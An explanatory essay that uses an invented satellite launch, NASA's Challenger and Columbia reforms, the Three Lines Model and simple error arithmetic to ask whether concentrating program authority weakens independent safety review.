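# Does consolidating program authority weaken independent safety review?

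## What program authority and independent review are

Program authority is the power to set a program's budget, schedule and technical requirements and to decide when its product is released. Space agencies, aircraft makers, drug companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must all give that power to some person or group. They also employ safety testers, security engineers and staff who vet data to look for reasons to delay release. Specialised review is checking by experts in one kind of failure. It is independent to the extent that whoever holds program authority cannot decide what the reviewers find or what happens to them as a result.

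Critics and defenders disagree about what happens when an organisation concentrates program authority in one executive. Critics say reviewers lose the practical power to object, because the executive they would have to oppose controls their funding, their promotion and the rules they apply. Defenders answer that dividing authority makes it unclear who is responsible and separates reviewers from the work they are supposed to understand. Both claims are about how a warning moves through an organisation, which an invented case can illustrate.

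### A defect seven days before launch

A space agency plans to launch a weather satellite in seven days. The next opportunity is five months away, and keeping the team together until then would cost $30 million. A tester has been cycling a spare fuel valve at low temperature, and it has stuck on 2 of 40 runs. The written requirement allows no failures. The engineers who designed the valve blame the test rig, and they may be right.

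Suppose the agency has a single-executive structure, in which one program head holds program authority and also commands the tester. The tester's team leader reports the result to her. She can delay the launch, order more runs, rewrite the requirement so that two failures in forty pass, or grant a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed with a product that does not meet a requirement. This arrangement has real merits. She knows what the delay would cost and what the valve does, she can decide in an afternoon, and she is clearly responsible if the satellite fails. But the delay would come out of her budget, and she writes the tester's appraisal. The tester knows this when he drafts his report, and he need not be a coward to write "possible rig anomaly, further work after launch". Any harm would come from that wording, before anyone had overruled him, and no rule obliges anyone outside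 the program to read the report.

Suppose instead that the program head keeps the budget, the schedule and the launch decision, but a technical authority, which is a person or office outside the program, owns the technical requirements and decides on exceptions to them. The program head can no longer rewrite the valve requirement. She has to request a waiver, with reasons, from someone who gains nothing from an on-time launch.

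NASA built its own version of this arrangement after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and describes it in a governance handbook last revised in December 2023. NASA (2020) separates programmatic from technical authority, funds the technical authorities independently of the programs they check, and has them rule on waivers. They must also formally agree before a program accepts a risk to safety or mission success. The program manager must accept the risk too and remains "ultimately responsible" for the outcome, so she loses only the power to excuse herself from a rule.

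Under the procedure in NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, archived in 2008, a continuing disagreement between the two about the valve would rise one level at a time in both chains of command, to the agency's Administrator if necessary. Under NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, from the same archive, anyone who thought a disagreement important enough could also ask to have it recorded and decided by higher management. The tester's forty runs would then reach someone senior to both sides. That person is still one executive, though, and this kind of technical authority is independent of the program but not of the agency.

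The last structure is multi-headed oversight, in which several people or bodies, none subordinate to another, share the power to approve or refuse. For example, the launch might need four signatures, from the program head, the agency safety director, the launch site, and the weather service that will own the satellite. The tester can take his result to any of them, and none of them can suppress it alone. Any one refusal stops the launch. But the weather service assumes that the safety director has examined the valve, while the safety director has had the file for only two days and relies on the designers. If three want to launch and one refuses, they have no common superior to settle the dispute, so they bargain or wait. Under a majority vote instead, the one approver who understood the valve may lose three to one.

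### Six questions about a reviewer

"Independent" covers several facts about a reviewer's position, and an outsider can check each one in a contract, a budget or a set of rules. The table lists these facts for the satellite. The reviewer is the tester in the single-executive column, the technical authority in the middle column, and any approver other than the program head in the last column.

| Question | Single executive who commands the reviewer | Single executive facing a technical authority | Four equal approvers |
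|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the reviewer? | The program head | The agency's chief, through a separate chain | Each approver's own organisation |
| Who pays? | The program | A budget outside the program | Each approver's own organisation |
| Who receives the findings? | The program head | The program head and the technical authority | All four |
| What may the reviewer see? | Usually everything, at the program head's pleasure | The technical file and the waiver request | Whatever the program sends over |
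| Who can stop the launch? | The program head | The program head, or the technical authority by refusing a waiver | Any one of the four |
| Who settles a disagreement? | The program head | The nearest superior common to both | Nobody |

No column is best on every row. The tester who works for the program head has the weakest position on five of the six rows but can probably observe the valve most closely.

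Appointment and pay get the most attention. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the most advanced AI systems, proposes an outside body to judge companies' answers about who holds that control. It tests the body's own independence by asking who can remove a member and who pays them. The emphasis is reasonable, since both affect reviewers while they are still deciding what to say. But appointment and pay alone do not settle whether a reviewer is independent. An auditor at an entirely separate firm can still believe that future contracts or continued access depend on favourable findings, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. One remedy is to cap the share of an auditor's revenue from a single client, though the same paper concedes that thresholds of 10 or 15 percent may be hard to meet in an industry with so few clients.

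Stop authority, the power to halt work or a release without the program head's consent, is easy to write down but hard to verify. A tester might have a formal right to halt the launch but expect that using it would end his career. This is presumably why *Who Can Say No?* asks companies to name the person who holds this authority and to show that someone has exercised or independently tested it, or else to state that neither has happened.

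### The Three Lines Model

Many companies describe their internal checks in terms that come from finance. Britain's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (Protecht, 2026), a commentary by a seller of risk-management software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published its own version in 2013, then dropped the word "defence" in 2020. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) reports that most listed companies have implemented the model.

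In the position paper that it replaced in July 2026, the IIA assigned the work of managing risk as follows:

- **First line:** the managers and staff who deliver the product. They own its risks.
- **Second line:** specialists in risk, security, compliance or quality, who support the operating managers, monitor them and challenge them.
- **Third line:** internal audit, which gives the board of directors an independent judgement on whether the organisation manages its risks adequately.

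One team may hold more than one of these roles. On the satellite, the program head and her engineers are the first line, and the tester belongs to the second. An internal auditor would check whether failed tests in general reach the people who ought to decide on them, rather than examine the valve itself. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) draws the same lines for a company that provides AI services: the department that develops and operates the system, a risk management department, and internal audit.

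The model protects internal auditors rather well. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the auditor without managers present. The auditors have access to whatever people and data they need. In exchange, they make no management decisions, so they cannot stop a launch. They firmly hold four of the six components of independence but lack stop authority. The protection is also incomplete. Schuett, who wants AI developers to set up an internal audit function, warns that it adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its auditors can recognise a bad practice.

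Specialists in the second line have much less independence. Their head may report directly to the board, as the law requires at some regulated financial institutions. Even then, the IIA wrote, they are "never fully independent from management", because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. Most safety testers, security engineers and data checkers sit in the second line, so an organisation can follow the model fully and still leave the tester with the satellite valve under the program head.

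The IIA's July 2026 statement does not appear to change that. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm, Mims (2026) finds the core structure intact, with specialists separate enough from operations to notice patterns and emerging risks. The IIA adds on its *Statements of Position* page that a chief auditor who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards, because auditors should not review their own work.

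### Consolidating a program and consolidating its specialists

People use "consolidation" for two changes that can have opposite effects on a reviewer. Consolidating a program means putting its budget, schedule, requirements and release decisions under one executive. Consolidating specialists means gathering testers, security staff or data checkers from many projects into one office with its own head and budget.

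Suppose the space agency runs ten satellite projects, each with four testers on its payroll. If the agency moves all forty testers into one office, the tester with the sticking valve would report to someone who loses nothing if the launch is late, and his new colleagues may have seen the same valve stick on other projects. If the agency instead puts one executive in charge of all ten projects and leaves the testers on the project payrolls, every tester would work for the person whose schedule he threatens. Both changes make the organisation chart look more centralised, but the first reduces the program head's power over the testers, while the second puts them all under one program executive.

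An organisation can make both changes together by creating a strong specialist office and placing it under the executive who runs development. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* describes a similar change under way in July 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with safety teams due to report to a vice president of research and safety. The specialists may gain rank and early access to the work, but they also report to someone who is responsible for progress.

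There is a respectable argument for bringing specialists closer together. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) argues that risks become harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself, and recommends that audit, risk and compliance staff coordinate their work while keeping their separate roles. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 professionals, in which 60 percent of organisations had not begun such coordination or were in its early stages, and 9 percent called theirs mature. Those figures measure how many organisations have tried coordination, not whether those that did caught more defects. Coordination is also a milder step than a merger. A single office adds the risk of shared error, a mistake that several reviewers make together because they have the same superior, data or assumptions. For example, forty testers who all rely on one faulty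 rig can let ten satellites fly with the same valve defect.

Real reorganisations tend to mix these changes. In May 2026 NASA (2026) announced that it would merge its two human spaceflight directorates, have the mission directorates report directly to the Administrator, and make the associate administrator its chief engineer as well. Under the 2023 handbook, the mission directorates had reported to the associate administrator, who was also in the chain of engineering authority, so he could end up deciding a dispute between a program and its engineers. On the new chart, the nearest superior they share is the Administrator. The chart alone does not show whether the new arrangement will give the engineers a stronger advocate or leave their authority with an official who has many other duties.

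### What would count as an answer

Giving one executive more of the program authority would weaken independent review if an organisation's specialised reviewers then found fewer serious defects, reported fewer of those they found, or prevailed less often when they were right. Each of these effects would leave different evidence.

Critics of consolidation would have a stronger case if equally skilled reviewers reached more favorable conclusions when the program paid or appointed them, if programs that grant their own waivers granted more of them as a deadline approached, or if outsiders who repeated a test found failures that insiders had never reported. Evidence that separate reviewers missed defects known to engineers inside the program would support the defenders, as would evidence that joint approvers each relied on another to check, or that bodies with several heads made decisions later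 but no better.

Some of the most vivid evidence should be given less weight. Investigators study organisations that had an accident and rarely visit those with the same structure and no accident, so a structure can look dangerous merely because it is common. A low count of objections may mean that the product is sound or that staff are afraid to object. Accident counts also leave out the opposite error, such as a reviewer holding back a good satellite for five months, which no commission will investigate. The most informative comparisons keep the product and the reviewers the same and change a single row of the table, such as who pays. Reorganisations rarely allow this comparison because they usually change several rows at once.

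## How the number of approvers changes the errors made

Simple arithmetic can show which mistakes become more common when only the number of reviewers who must agree changes.

Approvers can err by approving something dangerous or by blocking something safe. Launching the weather satellite with a valve that sticks could lose the mission, while holding back a sound satellite wastes money and months. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors, but which is which depends on whether one first presumes the product safe or unsafe. The names "dangerous approval" and "wrongful block" avoid that confusion.

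### Hierarchies and polyarchies

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) gave the trade-off between these mistakes its standard form. It compares ways of organising fallible people who must choose among good and bad projects. In a hierarchy, a project passes up a chain and every level must approve it. In a polyarchy, several people decide separately and one approval is enough, much as an inventor refused by one bank can try another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the reverse. Which is better depends on how serious each mistake is in the particular setting, as *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, notes in its account of this work.

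"Hierarchy" here means an arrangement in which any level can reject a project and no level can reverse that rejection. The weather satellite's four signatories form a hierarchy in this sense, although none outranks another. A program head who can overrule her tester does not run one, because only her decision is binding. The theory treats her as a single reviewer with advisers, so the fact that hierarchies let fewer bad projects through does not support consolidated authority.

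A later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), added committees, in which a project needs a fixed number of votes. It derived the best size for each kind of organisation and the best level of consensus for a committee, given that evaluations take time and money.

### Three reviewers who each err one time in ten

Suppose that each of three reviewers approves 10 percent of dangerous products and refuses 10 percent of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If each holds a veto, a dangerous product gets through only when all three approve it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. But a safe product also needs all three approvals, and the probability of getting them is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the reviewers wrongly block 27.1 percent of safe products.

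If approval from any one reviewer is enough, the two figures swap. Under majority voting, the group errs only if at least two reviewers make the same mistake. The probability is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, that exactly two do so and 0.1 percent that all three do. The total is 2.8 percent, both for wrongly approving and for wrongly rejecting.

| Rule | Dangerous products approved | Safe products blocked |
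|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, each with a veto | 1% | 19% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three reviewers, any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A program head who faces a technical authority is close to the table's row with two vetoes. Two people with vetoes let through a tenth as many dangerous products as one person deciding alone, and block nearly twice as many safe ones.

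Majority voting makes fewer of both kinds of error than a single reviewer does. It is one of the intermediate forms that Christensen and Knudsen studied in 2010. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree*, they found that such forms reach trade-offs that neither a pure hierarchy nor a pure polyarchy can, but they require consulting more people.

Whether a majority also beats three vetoes depends on how likely a product is to be dangerous and how much is lost from each kind of error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) combines these into one number, K, which is the odds that a product is dangerous multiplied by the loss from a dangerous approval relative to that from a wrongful block. The expected loss, counted in wrongful blocks per safe product, is 0.271 + 0.001K with three vetoes and 0.028 + 0.028K with a majority.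 The two are equal when K is 9, and vetoes are better above that. By the same reasoning, letting any one reviewer approve is best when K is below one ninth.

If one satellite in twenty has a dangerous defect, the odds of a defect are 1 to 19, and K exceeds 9 only if a dangerous launch costs more than 171 wrongful delays. At $30 million a delay, that threshold is about $5.1 billion, more than a weather satellite is likely to be worth, so this agency would do better to require approval from two of three reviewers than to give each a veto. If half of its satellites had dangerous defects, the threshold would fall to 9 delays, or $270 million, and vetoes might well be the better choice. They might also be better at the lower defect rate for a crewed spacecraft.

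The analysis so far treats the three reviewers as interchangeable, but organisations employ specialists because they are better at judging some dangers. Suppose a valve specialist misses 2 percent of dangerous valves, while two colleagues from other fields each miss 40 percent. If all three have vetoes, 0.3 percent of dangerous valves get through. Under majority voting, 17 percent get through because the two colleagues can outvote the specialist. That is more than eight times the rate if the specialist decided alone. Giving her the only veto on valves would keep the rate at 2 percent and avoid her colleagues' mistaken refusals. This is a reasonable argument for a technical authority, regardless of how many heads the agency has.

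### Heimann on NASA and Challenger

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that duplication and overlap in government, which reformers tend to regard as waste, can make an organisation more reliable. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, built on Landau's work with a theory that covers both approving an unsafe launch and needlessly delaying a safe one, and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. If a second office must also approve a launch, the duplication protects against disaster, but if the second office can approve the launch in place of the first, it protects against needless delay. An agency could therefore have plenty of duplication that prevents delay and be no safer for it.

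The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its seven astronauts died. Unusually cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a joint of one booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA to wait. NASA managers disputed the advice, and the company's managers withdrew it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who gave the final approval had not known of the original objection.

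Formally, this was a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, since the contractor and several levels of NASA each had to agree. But the contractor changed its refusal to an approval before anyone higher up could count the refusal, and the higher levels then relied on that approval. The launch therefore had several signatures but far fewer separate judgements about the seals. One accident cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that counting signatures can badly overstate the protection they give.

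Such agencies face political pressure in both directions. Heimann's *The control of the use of beneficial but potentially dangerous technologies* later extended the theory to the US Food and Drug Administration, which politicians tell not to hold up promising drugs and also to prevent any major accident. Heimann's *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies* (2005) refers to "cycles of failure" in which organisations can become trapped. One can imagine officials adding signatures after a disaster, and other officials removing them when years of delays without an accident have made the signatures look wasteful.

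NASA also responded to Challenger by setting up a program to assess risks independently of its normal engineering analyses, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. The program's manager, Benjamin Buchbinder, said its methods could detect common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several parts at once. A single fault can likewise cause several reviewers to fail at once.

### When the reviewers make the same mistake

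The 0.1 percent in the table depends on the three reviewers' mistakes being unrelated. Suppose instead that with probability *b* all of them follow one judgement, and otherwise they judge separately. Let *p* be the chance that one judgement misses a danger and *n* the number of reviewers, each with a veto. The chance that a dangerous product gets through is

*bp* + (1 − *b*)*p*ⁿ

With *b* = 0.2, *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 3, this is 0.02 + 0.0008, or 2.08 percent, which is about one failure in 48. An official who multiplied three separate error rates would report one in 1,000. So a fairly modest amount of shared error makes dangerous approvals about twenty times as common as the table suggests.

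Adding reviewers beyond three barely reduces dangerous approvals. Going from three reviewers to ten lowers the rate from 2.08 to 2.00 percent, and because *bp* does not depend on *n*, no number of reviewers can bring it below 2 percent. If the reviewers also share their mistaken refusals one time in five, the same change raises the share of good satellites wrongly blocked from about 24 percent to 54 percent. Halving *b* with only three reviewers would bring dangerous approvals down to 1.09 percent. Two reviewers whose errors are independent would have a rate of 1 percent, lower than any number of reviewers could reach with *b* at 0.2.

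A common superior may raise *b*, the probability that the reviewers' judgments are fully correlated rather than independent. She chooses their test rig, sets their test hours and, in a single-executive structure, can rewrite the requirement they apply. She also probably hires people who think as she does. If she says in a meeting that the rig is making a valve stick, three reviewers may each write much the same conclusion without conferring. If *b* reached 0.8, three reviewers with vetoes would let through 8.02 percent of dangerous products, compared with 10 percent for one reviewer. The form would still carry three signatures, so an outsider couldn't tell from the number of signatures that the reviews were less independent.

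A related model gives some support to this worry. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time where the power to appoint them is more centralised. A very capable person at the top improves many appointments at once, and presumably a poor one makes many worse. This does not imply that centralised appointments are worse on average. A defender of consolidation could fairly say that a good program head will choose good reviewers, but a set of vetoes protects least when all the reviewers are weak at the same time.

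However, separate superiors do not make *b* zero. The satellite's four equal approvers could all have signed relying on one mistaken analysis by the valve's designers. Giving reviewers new superiors may change *b* very little if they still have the same data.

None of these works measures how much people with the same superior share errors. Li and Hai measured shared error among AI models, which are easier to test in bulk. They had 28 language models approve or reject items with known correct answers, such as programs with and without a deliberate bug, and collected 174,384 votes. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, the typical correlation between repeated runs of the same model was 1.00, and a majority vote among three such runs was hardly better than a single run. Openly downloadable models from different families still had correlations of about 0.6. Li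 and Hai calculate that if each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, the correlations they found across families would leave a majority vote with between 21 and 90 percent of a single reviewer's error, however large the committee.

This evidence comes from AI models answering benchmark questions, and people who share a superior may be more or less varied than those models. Still, models from different families, built by different makers, made many of the same mistakes, which should lower confidence that separate organisations will judge independently.

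Li and Hai also compared ways of setting the number of votes needed for approval. Their measure of loss fell from 60.25 to 52.50 when a threshold that reflected the severity of each of the two mistakes replaced a simple majority, and to 50.77 when the threshold also allowed for shared errors. So about four fifths of the improvement came from accounting for severity. This partly agrees with the simple formula, but in Li and Hai's richer model shared error can change which voting rule is best. In the simple formula it never does, because it shrinks every rule's advantage in the same proportion.

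Shared errors can even make unanimous approval much weaker evidence of safety than approval with one dissent. Suppose ten reviewers err separately on safe products but share a single judgement on dangerous ones, perhaps because they all trust the same flawed test. Each still errs one time in ten. A dangerous product then gets either ten approvals or none, so nine approvals out of ten would prove the product safe. All ten reviewers would approve a safe product 35 percent of the time and a dangerous one 10 percent of the time. Real cases will be less extreme, but a program head who presents unanimous approvals should expect someone to ask where the reviewers got their data.

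### When each reviewer relies on the others

Reviewers may also work less hard because there are more of them. A careful reviewer who knows that nobody else is checking might miss 10 percent of the dangers. If three reviewers each independently miss a share *q*, all three miss *q* × *q* × *q*, which is more than 10 percent once *q* passes about 46 percent. Three reviewers who each miss half the dangers would let through 12.5 percent of them, so the agency would be safer with the one careful reviewer.

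That is a steep decline, from missing one danger in ten to missing nearly one in two. If each reviewer became only twice as likely to miss a danger, the three together would still miss just 0.8 percent. Shared error makes the arrangement more fragile. With *b* at 0.2, three reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer once each misses about 34 percent. The two problems are also likely to occur together, since a reviewer who reads a colleague's report instead of running his own test both reduces his effort and adopts his colleague's mistakes.

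The best-known argument that extra checkers can do harm comes from nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and many experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that this might leave the facilities less secure, and he gave three mechanisms:

- **Common-mode error:** one cause defeats several layers of protection at once. An additional guard can be that cause if he is working for the attackers.
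- **Social shirking:** each guard does less because he counts on the others.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel well protected take greater risks.

The argument about disloyal guards applies only partly to reviewers. A disloyal guard can open a gate that his colleagues are defending, but a corrupt reviewer who holds one of three vetoes cannot get a dangerous product past the other two. By approving it, he can at most reduce three checks to two. If any one reviewer can approve a product, however, a single corrupt reviewer is enough to let a dangerous one through, and each added reviewer gives a determined program head another person to approach.

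Overcompensation carries over more directly, because a program head may set a tighter schedule if she believes three reviewers will catch any problems. But with three vetoes and *b* at 0.2, her engineers would have to submit almost five times as many dangerous products to cancel the benefit of the reviewers.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. Because the simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that his mechanisms are coherent, but not how often they operate at a real plant.

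Specialists who replied to Sagan disagreed about how much his argument proves. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, described other ways a larger guard force could do harm, such as making guards feel less like valued members of a team. He cited interviews with guards as some evidence that such effects were occurring at American plants. But he concluded that these arguments are reasons to think carefully about the number of guards, and that adding more could still bring a substantial benefit. He says Sagan acknowledges this. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy had little relevance to the question and that planners should start by assessing the risks.

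Bunn's conclusion seems right for reviewers as well. Extra approvers do harm only under particular conditions, and the arithmetic roughly shows how bad those conditions must be. There may also be cheaper ways to improve safety. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ranks redundancy among the least effective and most costly approaches to designing for safety, and favors removing hazards or making them much less likely. For the satellite, that would mean using a valve that does not stick in the cold rather than adding a fourth approver.

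### What the models leave out

The percentages in the table leave out cost, and the calculation that includes it treats the agency as one person who bears all of it. In practice, different people bear the consequences of different errors. If the satellite fails, investigators will want to know who signed the approval. If a good satellite is delayed five months, the program head loses money, but the reviewer who delayed it will probably face no consequences. That gives the reviewer a reason to refuse too often, whereas one who depends on the program for his pay or promotion has a reason to refuse too rarely. Error rates therefore depend on the reviewer's position, and a 10 percent rate measured in one organisation may not hold in another.

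Sah and Stiglitz wrote in 1986 that an organisation's structure affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors combine. Most of the simple arithmetic covers only how errors combine. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, objected that earlier work on redundancy took agencies' behaviour as given and so left out problems such as agencies relying on one another to do the work. In Ting's model, a political superior decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies may have different goals from the superior and can choose how hard to work. This is closer to the position of a safety office inside a program, because the program's head may sometimes not want the office to find problems.

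Reducing a review to a yes or no also discards most of what the reviewer knows. A program head learns more from "two failures in forty cold runs" than from "refused", and she might respond by ordering another hundred runs, which neither approves nor blocks the launch. Discussion can help by spreading the one piece of knowledge that matters, but it can also spread the program head's opinion of the test rig.

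The numbers are hard to obtain. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that redundancy is a "design paradigm" that frames how regulators assess every complex technical system. If so, officials may credit a product with the reliability of three independent checks before anyone has established that the checks are independent. An organisation could test its own reviewers as Li and Hai tested language models, by hiding known defects in the files it sends them and recording who misses which. A few dozen such files would show whether three reviewers tend to miss the same defects, although someone other than the program head would need to choose the defects and see the results.

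Every calculation here also assumes that a refusal is final. If the program head can rewrite the requirement or excuse the satellite from meeting it, she can override a reviewer who correctly finds the valve unsafe, and the three vetoes in the table work only when she chooses to respect them.

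## Who may waive a safety requirement: NASA after Columbia

In 2003 NASA's space shuttle program had 3,233 waivers in force for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. The program had the authority to grant waivers and was also responsible for launching on time, so its managers could waive a requirement they were finding hard to meet.

About 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Columbia broke apart during its return on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to the foam and to NASA's organisation, which gave the shuttle program authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and waivers.

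### How the program came to oversee itself

This arrangement developed piecemeal. NASA had a reliability and quality office in the early 1960s, but the human spaceflight program paid for it, and by 1963 it had disappeared from the organisation chart. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in January 1967, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which still advises NASA, and required the agency to set up separate safety offices. The programs these offices checked continued to fund them.

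The Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of Challenger in 1986, wanted a safety office whose head would report to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July but gave its head no such authority, and the programs still funded the safety staff at the field centres. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected to this in 1990 and called for central funding. NASA had not introduced it when Columbia was lost.

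Cost-cutting then weakened the checks that remained. From 1996 NASA handed most shuttle work to one contractor, United Space Alliance. NASA moved from "oversight", in which government inspectors examined the work, to "insight", in which they followed the contractor's results through reviews and statistics, and it cut mandatory inspections by more than half. The Advisory Panel reviewed the new contract in 1996 and found no unacceptable risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team concluded that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough and that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed that an independent safety office hold one of three "keys" to every launch, which would have given the office stop authority.

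By then the program manager had a safety staff of one. The program bought any other safety services from NASA's field centres, so its budget determined how much checking it received. The Board wrote that programs sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them." One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the program and NASA headquarters on shuttle safety. He advised the program manager and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own work.

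Safety staff depended on the program for engineering analysis as well as money. They could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so they could either approve the program's engineering work or argue against it in a committee where the other side nearly always had more information. Guaranteeing their salaries would not have solved this problem.

### How a breach of requirements became a maintenance problem

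The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to strike its heat shield. Foam struck it anyway on flight after flight, but the shuttles returned and technicians repaired the damage. Over 22 years, managers came to regard foam as a maintenance matter. According to the briefing prepared for a House Committee on Science hearing seven months after the accident, waivers allowed the shuttle to keep flying with the problem unsolved (*NASA's Response to the Columbia Report*, 2003).

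In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam came off the fuel tank near the struts that held the shuttle's nose, and hit a booster rocket. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss and agreed to launch. They did not discuss the strike at the review for Columbia. After foam hit Columbia, the chair of the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, looked back at the reasoning for the earlier decision and called it "lousy" in an email.

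Every organisation involved in a shuttle flight took part in those readiness reviews, but they all relied on the same weak analysis of foam. NASA's problem database made the error harder to notice because it included foam strikes only if someone had formally declared them in-flight anomalies. It therefore contained less evidence of foam strikes when managers worried less about them.

During the flight, a group of NASA and contractor engineers called the Debris Assessment Team tried to work out how badly the foam had damaged the wing. Its main tool was a computer model called Crater, but the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model. The Boeing engineers who ran it had recently taken over the job from a more experienced group in California and were working without that group's guidance for the first time.

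The team wanted photographs of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. It sent its request through the engineering department at Johnson instead of the Mission Management Team, and managers thought the engineers wanted the photographs but the flight did not need them. Meanwhile, other NASA staff had begun asking the Defense Department for help. On 22 January, six days after launch, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, could find no one with a formal requirement for the photographs and stopped the request.

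Engineers at two NASA centres kept exchanging worried emails, none of which reached the Mission Management Team. The damage assessment took 40 minutes to present to a lower-level group, even after cuts, but the Mission Management Team spent only three minutes on it. The safety staff who attended were largely silent. Managers believed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle in orbit. Analysts working for the Board later concluded that a second shuttle might have reached the crew in time.

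The engineers could not get photographs of the wing until they showed that it was dangerous, which they could not do without the photographs. The Board called this an inversion of the burden of proof. If managers had required proof that Columbia was safe, they would have needed the photographs too, because nobody could use the Crater model to show that the wing was intact. Morton Thiokol's engineers had been in a similar position the night before Challenger's launch, because they could not prove that the seals would fail.

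When the evidence is poor, as it often is for a new or rarely flown machine, the outcome therefore depends on the rule about burden of proof. The person who can grant waivers has much control over that rule. A program manager under pressure to launch can treat the absence of proof as permission, while a technical authority with no launch date to meet has less reason to do so.

### What the Board recommended

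The Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and for all waivers to them. Its minimum duties were to:

- develop and maintain technical standards for every shuttle project;
- be the only body that could grant waivers to those standards;
- analyse trends and risks at every level, from subsystems to the whole enterprise;
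- own the systems for analysing possible failures and reporting hazards;
- analyse hazards across the shuttle as a whole;
- decide what counted as an anomalous event;
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch;
- approve the terms on which NASA would recertify the ageing fleet.

The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no connection to schedule or program cost. In separate recommendations, the Board wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and command the shuttle's entire safety organisation. It also wanted NASA to reorganise the office responsible for integrating the shuttle's parts so that it covered all of them, including the orbiter.

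Putting the safety staff under one headquarters office would consolidate specialists, and a stronger integration office would consolidate part of the program, so these proposals are not a general case for dividing power. The Board had found that nobody in program management was responsible for assessing the shuttle's total risk. It also found that several offices had handled the foam problem at different times, but none had followed it through. Defenders of a single executive warn about this kind of confusion, yet it existed inside a program that held nearly every power.

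To support its case, the Board compared NASA with two naval submarine programs and with the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the US Air Force. The corporation has its own laboratories and some 2,200 technical staff, and it tells the Air Force in writing whether a rocket is ready. The Board reported a 2.9 percent probability of failure for expendable rockets launched with this process, against 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. But the figures come from a 2002 briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and military and commercial rockets differ in design, maturity and budget as well as in who checks them. The corporation also had the capacity to do its own analysis, which NASA's safety staff lacked, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that capacity from the effect of independence.

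### NASA's difficulties in carrying it out

NASA accepted the Board's findings and published a plan on 8 September 2003. Two days later Sherwood Boehlert, chair of the House Committee on Science, told NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe that the plan was "pretty much silent" on how NASA would create the technical authority. NASA officials said they were still working out how to respond. The Board had made the change fairly easy to postpone, since it required only a detailed reorganisation plan before the next flight and allowed NASA to carry out the plan afterwards.

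In July NASA had set up a safety centre at its Langley site in Virginia and described it as consistent with the Board's thinking. When the Board publicly disagreed, NASA withdrew the description.

O'Keefe had a more principled objection to outside approval. According to the committee's briefing, he feared it would make it less clear that NASA's own managers were accountable for safety. After Challenger, a team from the National Academy of Sciences could reject NASA's proposed technical changes, and it turned down the agency's first two designs for a new booster joint. The Academy offered similar help in 2003, but NASA apparently declined. O'Keefe appointed a task group to assess the agency's progress, but it seemingly could only advise.

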